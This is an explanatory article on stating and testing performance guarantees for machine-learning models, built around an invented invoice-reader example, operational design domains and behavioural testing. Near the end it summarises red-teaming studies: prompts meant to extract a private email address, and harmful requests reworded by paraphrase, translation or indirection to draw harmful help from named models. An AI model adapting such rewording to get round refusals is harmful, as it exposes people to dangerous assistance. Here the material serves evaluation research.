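# Performance guarantees for machine learning models: promising in advance how a model will behave on a class of inputs

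## What a performance guarantee is, and why trained models rarely come with one

A performance guarantee, or promise for short, is a statement, made before use, that a specific system will behave in a stated way on a stated class of inputs. It includes the conditions under which it holds and how strong it is. Such guarantees are common in engineering but rare for machine learning models, which are programs that get their behaviour from examples (a process called training) instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

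A resistor's data sheet guarantees its resistance to within a tolerance of perhaps one per cent over a stated temperature range. The maker can guarantee this because the physics is well understood, few conditions matter, and the factory can measure the parts. A verified program comes with a stronger guarantee. Its author writes a specification and proves that the code meets it for every possible input. For a sorting routine, the specification would be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in sorted order.

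A trained model has neither kind of backing. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and nobody can tell from those numbers where the model will fail. Usually there is also no full specification that the model could be proved to meet. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists this problem first among the difficulties with general-purpose models, which have no single task or distribution of inputs on which to judge them.

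Narrow models have the problem too. In an invented example, with illustrative figures throughout, a model reads the total due from one-page English invoices, some digital and some scanned, and its supplier promises that it will be exactly right at least 99% of the time. "Exactly right" is not a specification, because nobody can define, pixel by pixel, which images are invoices and which marks on them are the total, and anyone who could would have little need for the model.

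### The terms of the promise

The *input class* is the set of inputs that a promise covers, together with how often each kind should turn up. Statisticians call the second half of that a distribution. Suppose the supplier expects 80% digital invoices and 20% scans. The *failure rate* is the probability that the system breaks the promised behaviour on an input drawn from the class. If D(x) is the probability of drawing input x, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on x, then

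failure rate = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x in the class.

Suppose the model misreads 0.1% of digital invoices and 4.6% of scans. The failure rate over D is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 4.6% = 1.0%, so the promise holds. But for a customer who scans every invoice, D is different, and the same model misreads about one invoice in 22.

The supplier's promise is an *average guarantee*. It covers the failure rate over the whole class, so it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular invoice. An *every-input guarantee* holds for each input in the class. For the invoice reader, it would mean that f(x) stays below 1% for every page in the class, even the most smudged scan. It would still hold if the mix of invoices changed, because it doesn't depend on D.

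Even when the page doesn't change, f(x) is a probability because many models choose their outputs partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much, but setting it to zero does not remove the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider offers that setting, and outcomes still differed from run to run. Known causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the way busy servers group requests. Their consistency measure for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest across all 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These were agents, models that take many steps with tools such as a web browser, so small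 differences could grow. An invoice reader that answers in one step would probably vary less, but one test run per invoice is still a single draw from f(x).

The supplier can't observe the failure rate directly, so it tests a sample of invoices and computes an upper bound from the results. If the sample happens to contain unusually few failures, the bound can be too low. The *confidence level* is how often the procedure would give a true bound over repeated test samples. If a hundred suppliers each drew a fresh sample and applied a 95% procedure, about 95 of them would get true bounds. This 95% describes the testing method and is easy to confuse with the 99% in the promise, which is about the invoices.

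### A score, a forecast and a guarantee

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answered correctly under particular settings. A forecast is an estimate of how the model will behave on inputs it has not met yet, and the person who makes it breaks no promise if it turns out wrong. A guarantee commits its maker to a claim with stated limits, which a customer who checks enough inputs could show to be false. A score can serve as evidence for a forecast or a guarantee once someone has argued that the test questions resemble the inputs in use, but people often skip that argument.

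Even where the resemblance is good, an average leaves out most of what a user wants to know. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) pairs 339 mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam with the error rate of a nationwide cohort of examinees on each question, to check whether models fail on the questions that people find hard. Models with nearly the same score failed on very different questions. Some failed where the examinees did, while others solved the hardest questions but missed ones that most examinees got right. A school choosing a tutoring system would care a great deal about that difference.

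The score also depends on which inputs the tester includes. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on multiplication. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99. Sato also measured each model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it solves every instance. It was 33 for the smaller model and 42 for the larger. The horizon covers every input up to that size because there are few enough to test them all. But each horizon was measured with one fixed prompt, and rewording the request moved the smaller model's from 33 to 46.

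Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one fails on recognisable tasks and the other fails at random, or if one makes formatting slips and the other deletes files. If the invoice reader's errors all occur on scans with a coffee stain across the total, a clerk can catch them by checking the stained scans, but if they can occur on any scan, the clerk has to recheck everything and the 99% accuracy saves very little work.

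### Is there a safe zone of easy tasks?

Difficulty seems like a natural way to predict where a model will make errors. An accountant who can untangle a company's books can also add up a restaurant bill, and a user who has seen a model solve hard problems will tend to trust it with easy ones.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested that assumption in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They compared the errors of models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-science project BLOOM, with how difficult people find the tasks. Accuracy fell as tasks got harder for people, but it did not reach 100% even on easy ones. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, says there is no "safe zone" in which users can trust the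 models to work perfectly. Newer models had improved on hard tasks but barely on easy ones, so the mismatch with human expectations had grown. They were also much more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline. Human checkers often passed wrong answers as correct, even on tasks they recognised as hard and with "I'm not sure" as an option.

Those models have since been superseded. Zhou and colleagues later collected failures from OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others, but they call these examples anecdotal, and a list of failures doesn't show how often a model fails.

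Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on the next generation in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited 97 well-known puzzles as lightly as possible to make each one trivial. In one original, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. Leading models, including ones that reason at length before answering, did well on the hard originals and poorly on the trivial versions. Every model did better when the researchers retold the trivial puzzles in a new setting, so memory of the famous originals was at least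 part of the problem. The invoice reader could fail in a similar way on a page that looks almost exactly like a common template but has the total in a different box.

More recent models also have gaps. Sato found that the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. It was also wrong about whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of ones. Sato asked for answers without working and gave the model no calculator. A system with a calculator might never fail at multiplication. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) tested people and models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Each task had only five items, so the results for single tasks are rough, but the overall gap is far too wide to be chance.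 The six models solved largely different items, so experience with one is a poor guide to another.

However, with its reasoning turned up, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 99.4% of the Korean exam questions, and Park and colleagues found that the strongest models made fewer errors than the examinees at every level of difficulty. In some subjects, the range of questions that models answer almost perfectly has clearly grown since 2024. Even so, among 204 easier questions, extra reasoning led one Qwen model to get 11 wrong that its quick-answering counterpart had solved. The claim that models are bad at easy things is now much weaker, but the evidence still supports the narrower claim that human difficulty does not mark the boundary of what models can do.

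### How well people predict a model's successes

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a web game that tests whether people who have used a model a lot develop a feel for it that no rule of thumb captures. The average player did worse than someone who left every answer at the default of 50% would have. Players see a question and enter the probability that GPT-4 will answer it correctly. Their penalty is the log-loss, −ln q, where q is the probability they gave to what actually happened. An answer of 50% always gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. On a results page that Carlini provides, the average loss of other players is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions, and the mean over all 28 is about 1.4.

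Log-loss penalises overconfidence heavily (a player who is 99.9% sure and wrong receives a loss of 6.9), so players may have guessed the right side slightly more often than not. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the result as marginally better than chance. Carlini also invited readers to submit questions with surprising outcomes, so the set probably over-represents them, and he warns that it covers GPT-4 as it was at launch.

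Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form such beliefs. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements over 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them from the text.

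The researchers then used that small model to simulate people's expectations and measured how well eight language models matched them. For a user who relies on a model when success seems more than 50% likely, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who demands 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, behind much smaller models, and Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, scored highest, at 0.392. The exact ranking deserves little weight because those differences are small, they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are simulated.

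The mechanism behind it is more persuasive. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second does at least as well on every question. But its users may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics, give it single-variable calculus problems too, and end up with more errors than users of the weaker model.

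An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A customer who sees the invoice reader handle a crumpled French receipt will probably assume it can also handle clean English scans. A supplier who promises 99% therefore can't leave customers to work out where the model is safe to use.

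### Prove everything, or find out where it works

One response is to aim for the kind of guarantee the sorting routine has. On this view, a real guarantee covers every input, and work on trained models should move towards specifications and proofs, even though proofs about neural networks are still partial. A proof covers pages that nobody thought to test, and it still holds when a customer scans everything or a fraudster doctors an invoice, as long as their pages fall inside the class. But it requires a formal account of what counts as success. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, relies on a model of the world that connects the system's outputs to their consequences, and someone has to build that model correctly.

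*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that full verification is no longer feasible for many AI systems and that average accuracy is no longer enough. It proposes a middle course, which is to predict for each input whether the system will succeed. On this view, an imperfect system is useful if people can tell where it works. The paper's main illustration has six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of journeys. System A fails on winding roads, B fails in fog, C and D depend on both conditions, and E and F fail in no simple pattern. The owner of A can still use it on straight roads, but the owner of F has no simple rule for which journeys to avoid.

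Predictability alone is too easy a goal because, as the paper notes, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The goal has to include both success and predictability, and some of one has to be traded for the other. The predictor usually learns from past cases too, so it has its own failure rate, and the promise it supports again holds only on average.

How much that matters depends on the consequences of the remaining errors. For invoices, the supplier could let the model read the digital pages, where it errs once in a thousand, and pass the scans to a clerk. The remaining errors would cost some money and require a few apologies. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators work to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Counting failures alone could not show that a predictor fitted to past flights meets such a target, because it would require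 data from billions of flight hours. The case for proof is much stronger there, provided someone can specify what to prove.

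## Writing the promise down: inputs, behaviour and conditions

The claim "it reads invoices well" can't be disproved, because it doesn't specify which invoices count, how often the model has to be right or who decides. For a customer to hold a supplier to a promise, the promise must specify the class of inputs, the required behaviour and how to grade it, the strength of the guarantee, the exact system it covers and how long it is valid.

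### From "it reads invoices well" to a testable sentence

"Reads" can become "returns the total due". But a page may show a subtotal, a total with tax and a balance after a deposit, so the supplier has to pick one, say the balance still to pay. It also needs a grader, which is the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. Suppose two clerks read each test page separately, a third settles their disagreements, and a program compares the model's answer with theirs. The program needs a rule for formatting, or it might count "1250.00" as wrong where the clerks wrote "1,250.00". (Clerks make mistakes too, which limits how low a failure rate they can confirm.)

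The promise might define "invoices" as one-page English invoices that state a balance, 80% of them digital and 20% scans of at least 200 dots per inch. A program can check whether each page is the right kind of invoice, but someone has to count pages over weeks to notice that a customer has started sending only scans. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls for developers to describe both the limits of the input space and how often inputs occur, and to build the surrounding system so that only inputs inside that space reach the model.

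"Well" becomes a rate, at least 99% on average over the class, backed by a procedure with a 95% confidence level.

The word "it" needs as much care, because a model's output also depends on its instructions, tools and sampling settings. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives error bounds for language models that judge whether another model's outputs are safe. The bounds assume that the other model's weights, method of choosing words, standing instructions and mix of prompts stay the same between testing and use. Any change that alters the outputs reaching the judge requires computing the bounds again. For the invoice reader, "it" includes even a filter that sharpens scans before they reach the model.

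The supplier also sets an end date, since billing software and tax rules change even when the model doesn't. With invented figures throughout, the full promise reads:

> Reader 3.2 returns the balance still to pay, correct to the penny and in the right currency, for at least 99% of one-page English invoices that state such a balance. Of these invoices, 80% are digital files and 20% are scans of at least 200 dots per inch. Reader 3.2 runs with instruction set 14, temperature zero, one attempt per page and no other tools. Two clerks determine the correct balance, and a third settles disagreements. Each page counts once. The supplier supports the promise with a 95% confidence bound calculated from a random sample of such pages. The promise holds on average over this class of invoices, not for any particular page. It runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027 and ends early if any part of the system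 changes.

If a customer draws 1,000 pages at random from that mix and finds 30 wrong balances, that is strong evidence that the promise is false. Sending in restaurant receipts wouldn't test the promise, because it doesn't cover them.

### Ways to define the class

The class in that statement combines a rule about resolution with a description in words. Classes can be defined in other ways, and the definitions differ most in whether a program can run a membership test, which checks whether a new input belongs to the class before the model's answer goes out.

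| Definition | For the invoice reader | Can a program test a new page? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | One page, at least 200 dots per inch, tilted by less than 5° | Yes |
| A list of examples | Pages like these 5,000 | Yes, once someone fixes a measure of likeness |
| A sampling program | Pages that a given generator can produce | Sometimes, for simple templates |
| A description in words | "English invoices" | Only roughly; people do better |
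| A range of difficulty | At most 20 lines of items | Yes, if the page itself shows the difficulty |

Rules suit conditions that an instrument can measure. A railway example in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) limits the images of a part by brightness, by rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and by a shift of up to 5 millimetres. But a rule covers only what it measures, so a sharp scan with a coffee stain over the balance passes. The right limit for one condition can also depend on another. If small print needs 300 dots per inch and large print only 150, a single cut-off at 200 accepts some small print that is unreadable and rejects some large print that is readable. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of an aircraft's landing speed, which depends on weather and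 visibility, and say that some connections of this kind are almost impossible to define beforehand.

Their solution, developed at the German Aerospace Center, is to build the class from examples. Each recorded operating condition becomes a point in a space of measured parameters, with a bell-shaped "affinity" around it that falls from 1 at the point towards 0 far away. For a new condition x, the method combines its affinities to all N examples:

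α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)).

A page with affinity 0.6 to one example, 0.5 to another and 0 to the rest gets a score of α(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It belongs to the class if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the developers set on held-out examples to keep wrongful exclusions within a chosen limit. If a page known to be outside the class scores too high, the method narrows the curves that contribute most until the score is low enough. The boundary depends on where the examples lie, so a rare but legitimate layout can end up outside. How often a condition occurs doesn't affect the shape of the class, so the supplier still has to state the frequencies separately.

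A verbal description comes closest to what the customer means, but people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a credit note is an invoice or whether a page half in Welsh counts. A supplier could train a classifier to decide, but the classifier would also make errors. Christensen and colleagues leave trained detectors out of their method because a detector would itself need a defined domain.

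A promise can define its inputs by a range of difficulty when the size of the problem is visible in the input, as with Sato's multiplications up to a given number. If difficulty means how often people get a question wrong, nobody can tell whether a new question falls within the range. Even a visible range assumes that a model will fail on the hardest problems first. The models that solved hard puzzles but failed on trivial versions of them show that this can be false.

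In practice a supplier will probably want both a description in words of the inputs it means to cover and a rule it can enforce. The two will conflict on some pages, so the supplier has to state in the promise which one governs. If the rule governs, a restaurant menu that passes every check counts as an invoice, and any balance the model returns for it counts as a failure.

### The class that promises nothing

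A supplier could avoid this work by promising 99% on "pages the model handles well". In the formula for the failure rate, f(x) would then be close to zero by definition for every page in the class. The supplier could make the same promise about a model that reads only one invoice in a thousand. No failure could count against the promise, because any wrong answer would show that the page was outside the class.

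Circularity is often harder to spot. "Clearly legible scans" is circular if the supplier judges legibility only after a complaint, and so is "correctly worded requests" if the only evidence of bad wording is a bad answer. To avoid this, someone has to decide whether an input belongs to the class without looking at whether the model got it right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends using self-driving cars in the conditions where they are predictably safe. That advice gives a non-circular class for the imaginary car that fails on winding roads, because anyone can check a map for bends before setting off, but not for the one whose failures follow no simple pattern.

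A separate predictor that scores each page in advance also avoids the circularity, because its scores can turn out to be wrong. A class can be well defined but too small to be useful, so the promise should also state what share of the customer's pages the class covers.

### Prompt classes written as programs

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) define input classes with a small programming language of the same name. Each run of a Lumos program draws one random test case, gives it to the model and grades the answer. The program builds the case from a graph whose nodes stand for things such as a disease, a question or an obstacle, and the programmer sets weights for how often each node appears. The program therefore specifies both which inputs belong to the class and how often they occur.

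One of their programs tests whether a model that accepts images can tell when a car has to stop in the rain. Each run picks either a road barrier or an empty road, adds heavy rain and passes the scene to a driving simulator, which renders a picture. The model receives the picture and must answer whether the car needs to stop. The right answer follows from the program's choice (yes for a barrier, no for an empty road), so nobody has to label the pictures. After 200 independent runs, the program computes a range for the model's success rate at 95% confidence.

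On this test Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, had a success rate between 79% and 90% in hard rain and between 49% and 61% in clear weather. When it was asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was, its success rate was between 78% and 88% in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in rain. A promise about "driving scenes" that left out the weather would have hidden both differences. Chaudhary and colleagues call the drop in rain a critical safety risk, but the low rate depends heavily on the decision to grade only "yes" as correct. One of the failures they print says that a right turn is not advisable because visibility is poor, an answer many driving instructors would accept.

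Qwen2-VL is small and now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. The bounds also cover only pictures that the simulator can produce with those weights. Photographs of real rain on a lens lie outside the class, and nobody can run the program backwards on a photograph to check whether it belongs.

The same researchers provide evidence that sampling settings belong in the promise. They gave small Llama and Qwen models prompts meant to extract a private email address. Using one ordinary output per prompt, they put the chance that a model kept the address private between 94% and 99%. They then bounded the same chance over all the outputs the model could generate, instead of those from its default settings. For Qwen, the bounds averaged 52% to 76% over ten such tests.

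### Conditions of use on roads and in the air

Makers of automated vehicles were stating conditions of use, which they call an operational design domain, before anyone wrote prompts as programs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines this domain as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a system. These can include limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

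The regulation has most of the same parts as the invoice promise. The manufacturer must describe the domain and give the relevant software an identification number. The vehicle must pose no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines by comparison with manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations within the domain. The manufacturer must also explain how the system stays safe when conditions exceed the domain, for example by lowering the vehicle's top speed or bringing it to a safe stop. The invoice promise has no such clause, but a supplier could add one requiring pages outside the class to go to a clerk.

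The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on the approval of such vehicles. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its concept paper on machine learning that designers already record operating conditions, but less formally than AI requires. EASA therefore asks designers to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the trained part. Developers use the operational design domain to select training data and to monitor the data received in service.

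*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system's boundaries don't always match the boundaries of the data that matter to the model inside it. For example, a landing system's domain may limit position, speed and weather, while its model receives only pixels, so an approach in permitted weather could still produce an unfamiliar image. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers get no further guidance on how to define the domains that EASA asks for.

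*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for general-purpose models too, and observes that most assessments of algorithms ignore the conditions of use. Domains are harder to define for these models, because a vehicle manufacturer can list road types and weather, but a chatbot's users can type anything. A supplier can still define a domain for one use of such a model, as in the invoice promise.

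### The unit of the promise

The 99% also needs a unit. In one Lumos program, a conversation of three questions and answers counts as a single trial and passes only if all three answers are safe. In the invoice promise, the unit is a page. A customer who cares about whole batches would find that promise weak. At 99% per page, with independent errors, a batch of 200 pages is entirely correct only about 13% of the time.

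The choice matters even more for agents. If a task has 200 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the task succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. For 99% of such tasks to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 20,000 times.

But errors are rarely independent, because they often share a cause, such as an ambiguous instruction that affects the whole task. Suppose one task in ten is confusing and each of its 200 steps fails 1% of the time, while steps in the other nine never fail. The average step still fails 0.1% of the time, but the share of tasks that succeed rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 91%, because many of the failures occur in tasks that have already failed. If all 200 steps always succeeded or failed together, 99.9% of tasks would succeed. If no task had more than one failed step, 200 × 0.1% = 20% of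 tasks would fail. A success rate of 99.9% per step is therefore consistent with a task success rate anywhere between 80% and 99.9%, and finding the actual rate requires testing whole tasks. Even that range assumes that the 0.1% was measured on steps as they occur within tasks. A tester who starts each step from a clean state may measure a higher rate than the agent achieves halfway through a long task.

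Recovery can help more than clustering does. If the agent notices nine out of ten failed steps and succeeds when it retries them, the rate of uncorrected failures drops to about 0.01% per step. If errors are independent, about 98% of the 200-step tasks then succeed. But retrying helps little if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, and it can't reverse a payment the agent has already sent.

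## Building an evaluation suite that can support the promise

An evaluation suite is a collection of test inputs, graders and rules for running them, used to support a stated claim. A suite for the invoice promise has to represent the invoices that customers will send. A benchmark can rank models without representing the inputs of any particular use, because every model answers the same questions.

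The supplier of Reader 3.2 could collect every one-page English invoice that a group of typical customers received last quarter and pick test pages at random. Every page picked must stay in the test, even if the scan is poor. If the clerks discard scans they find hard to read, they remove the pages on which the model is most likely to fail, and the measured failure rate comes out too low.

The supplier should also decide before testing which slices, or parts of the class, to report separately. Digital files and scans are the obvious choice. Anyone who chooses slices after seeing 1,000 results can find some group of pages with no errors, such as invoices from plumbers, but a promise of 100% accuracy on them would rest on luck. Each slice needs enough pages to give a useful bound.

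The supplier should keep the model's output and the result for every page, not just the total. If a customer turns out to send only scans, the supplier can work out the failure rate for scans from results it already has. It can also see whether version 3.3 fails on the same pages as version 3.2 or on new ones, even when their total scores are identical.

Finally, the test pages must stay out of the model's training data and the grader must be accurate enough to support the claim, both of which are harder than they sound.

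### Measuring a rate and searching for faults

Suppose a tester suspects that coffee stains cause trouble, stains 200 invoices across the balance and finds that the model misreads 80 of them. (These figures are also invented.) The 80 failures are useful to the engineers, but 40% is not an estimate of the model's overall failure rate, because the tester chose pages that seemed likely to fail and didn't measure how often such pages occur. If one page in 1,000 has such a stain, stained pages add only 0.1% × 40% = 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate, though they might add far more for a customer who runs a café.

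Many searches are even harder to interpret because the tester adapts to what the model does. If a tester keeps editing a page until the model gets it wrong, every session ends in a failure, and the number of failures mostly reflects how persistent the tester was. A search that finds no failures is no better as a measurement, since the tester may have looked in the wrong places.

Random sampling, by contrast, can miss rare inputs. If one page in 1,000 has a stain, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. The sample can give a sound estimate of the overall rate and still miss a serious fault on stained pages.

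A supplier therefore needs both the random sample and the search for faults, and has to keep their results separate, because adding the 200 stained pages to the random sample would bias the estimate. When a search turns up a fault, the supplier can define the affected pages as a new slice, count how often such pages occur among customers' pages, and test the model on a fresh random sample of them.

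### Behavioural tests in the manner of CheckList

Searching works better with a plan. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that provides one. It adapts a common practice from software engineering, which is to check what a program does with chosen inputs and ignore how it works inside. The tester lists the capabilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

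A minimum-functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers. For the invoice reader, a program could generate hundreds of invoices, each with one item and one clearly labelled balance. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing the customer's name and address. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way. If the tester replaces every pound sign on a page with a euro sign, the model should return the same amount in euros.

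Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative. One classifier, based on Google's language model BERT, was right on 92.7% of a standard held-out test set, but it failed on 84.8% of constructed sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed on at least 90% of them.

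Both of BERT's figures can be correct. Since its overall error rate is 7.3%, the kind of sentence it gets wrong 84.8% of the time can make up at most about 9% of the held-out set. The constructed test exposed a real fault that the average had hidden, but it did not measure how often the fault would affect a user.

Those classifiers are long out of date, but the evidence that a plan helps people search for bugs doesn't depend on them. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

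### Testing without the right answers

Invariance and directional tests save a lot of labour because nobody has to know the right answer. The tester who changes a customer's address doesn't need to read the balance, only to check that the model returns the same one before and after. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. If M(x) is the model's output on input x, a metamorphic relation between two inputs has the form

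R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(M(x₁), M(x₂)).

Whenever the inputs have one relation, the outputs should have another. For example, if x₂ is the page x₁ tilted by 2°, the two outputs should be equal.

When a relation applies and the outputs violate it, at least one of them is wrong. So if the invoice reader gives different balances for the original and the tilted copy in 3% of pairs, at least 1.5% of its outputs are wrong, and we can establish this without a clerk reading any invoices. If the originals and the tilted copies both fairly represent the promised class, this is evidence against a 99% promise. Agreement is much weaker evidence for the promise, because a model that returns the subtotal instead of the balance for both copies also passes.

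In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers, implemented 36 of them and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things in a text are related. On average, the models' outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests, and the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations.

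The datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could also check what the method missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held, so the test passed. The task of naming relations probably inflates that figure, because several answers can be right and the researchers picked one at random to count as correct. The rate was still 13% to 23% on the other three tasks. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the outputs violated the relation. Comparing only the original answers with the labels would have missed any fault in those tests.

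Some of those violations were false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Often the change had damaged the input. One program misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so a different answer would be weak evidence of a fault in the model. When the researchers repeated the failing tests, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

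The models are old, and newer ones may well violate fewer relations. Tests of the invoice reader should also produce fewer false alarms than tests of these language tasks, because a program can tilt a page by exactly 2° and check whether two amounts are equal. But any model that makes the same mistake on both versions of an input will still pass. Real violations can also be hard to act on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a place in the code, while the cause of a violation may lie somewhere in billions of parameters.

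### How much the wording matters

For models that take typed requests, the most natural change to try is a different wording, but most benchmarks use only one wording per question. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put each of 370 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a translation, a mixture of two languages and an indirect version. They sent every version to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade whether each reply gave usable harmful help. On a sample of 185 replies, its verdicts agreed closely with a person's (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

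No single form was the most dangerous for every model, and different requests succeeded in different forms. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst single form drew harmful help for 14.9% of requests, while 27.8% of requests drew it in at least one form. That gap of 12.9 percentage points was the largest among the five models, and the smallest was 3.3 points, for GPT-4o-mini. Run-to-run variation doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because when the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, none of the 370 requests newly drew harmful help.

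The share of requests that succeed in at least one form can't be lower than the share for the worst form, and adding a sixth form could raise it but not lower it. Zhou, Yao and colleagues say that the five forms are not a sample from any defined population, and three of the four rewritten forms came from the same translation software. The gap therefore describes only this set of forms and can't serve as a failure rate for requests in general.

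The "at least one form" figure also measures something different from an average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help about 10% of the time averaged over the five forms, compared with 14.9% on the original wording. Testing only the original wording would therefore have overstated the average, yet missed almost half of the requests that succeeded in some form. The "at least one form" figure is more relevant to safety because a person who wants harmful help can reword the request, but the average matters more for a tool whose users ask once and aren't trying to break it.

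Users also vary their wording, which can greatly affect accuracy. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested question-answering systems that look up documents only when the model seems to need them. On questions that require several facts, a system built on the model QwQ-32B answered 63.4% correctly in the original wording and 50.6% after a program added spelling errors. In a set-up with a different search method, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.4% when people rewrote the questions in their own words.

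The annotators rewrote only 100 questions from each dataset, so the second drop is a rough estimate. Some of the machine-made misspellings would slow down a human reader too. Jang and colleagues report that the larger of their two models was more accurate but no steadier.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, wrote 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less between versions (R² = 0.70). This may mean that wording matters little on tasks the model does very well, but scores are capped at 100, so an instruction with an average near the top has little room to vary. The study also used only one model to answer and one to grade.

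The supplier of a chatbot should therefore sample requests as users typed them, misspellings included, instead of writing one tidy version of each. Common wordings then appear in the test about as often as in use, as an average guarantee requires. The supplier could also rewrite requests into a standard form before the model receives them. Reader 3.2 always gets the same instructions, but the page layout varies instead, and a random sample of real pages covers that variation too.

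### When the grader makes mistakes

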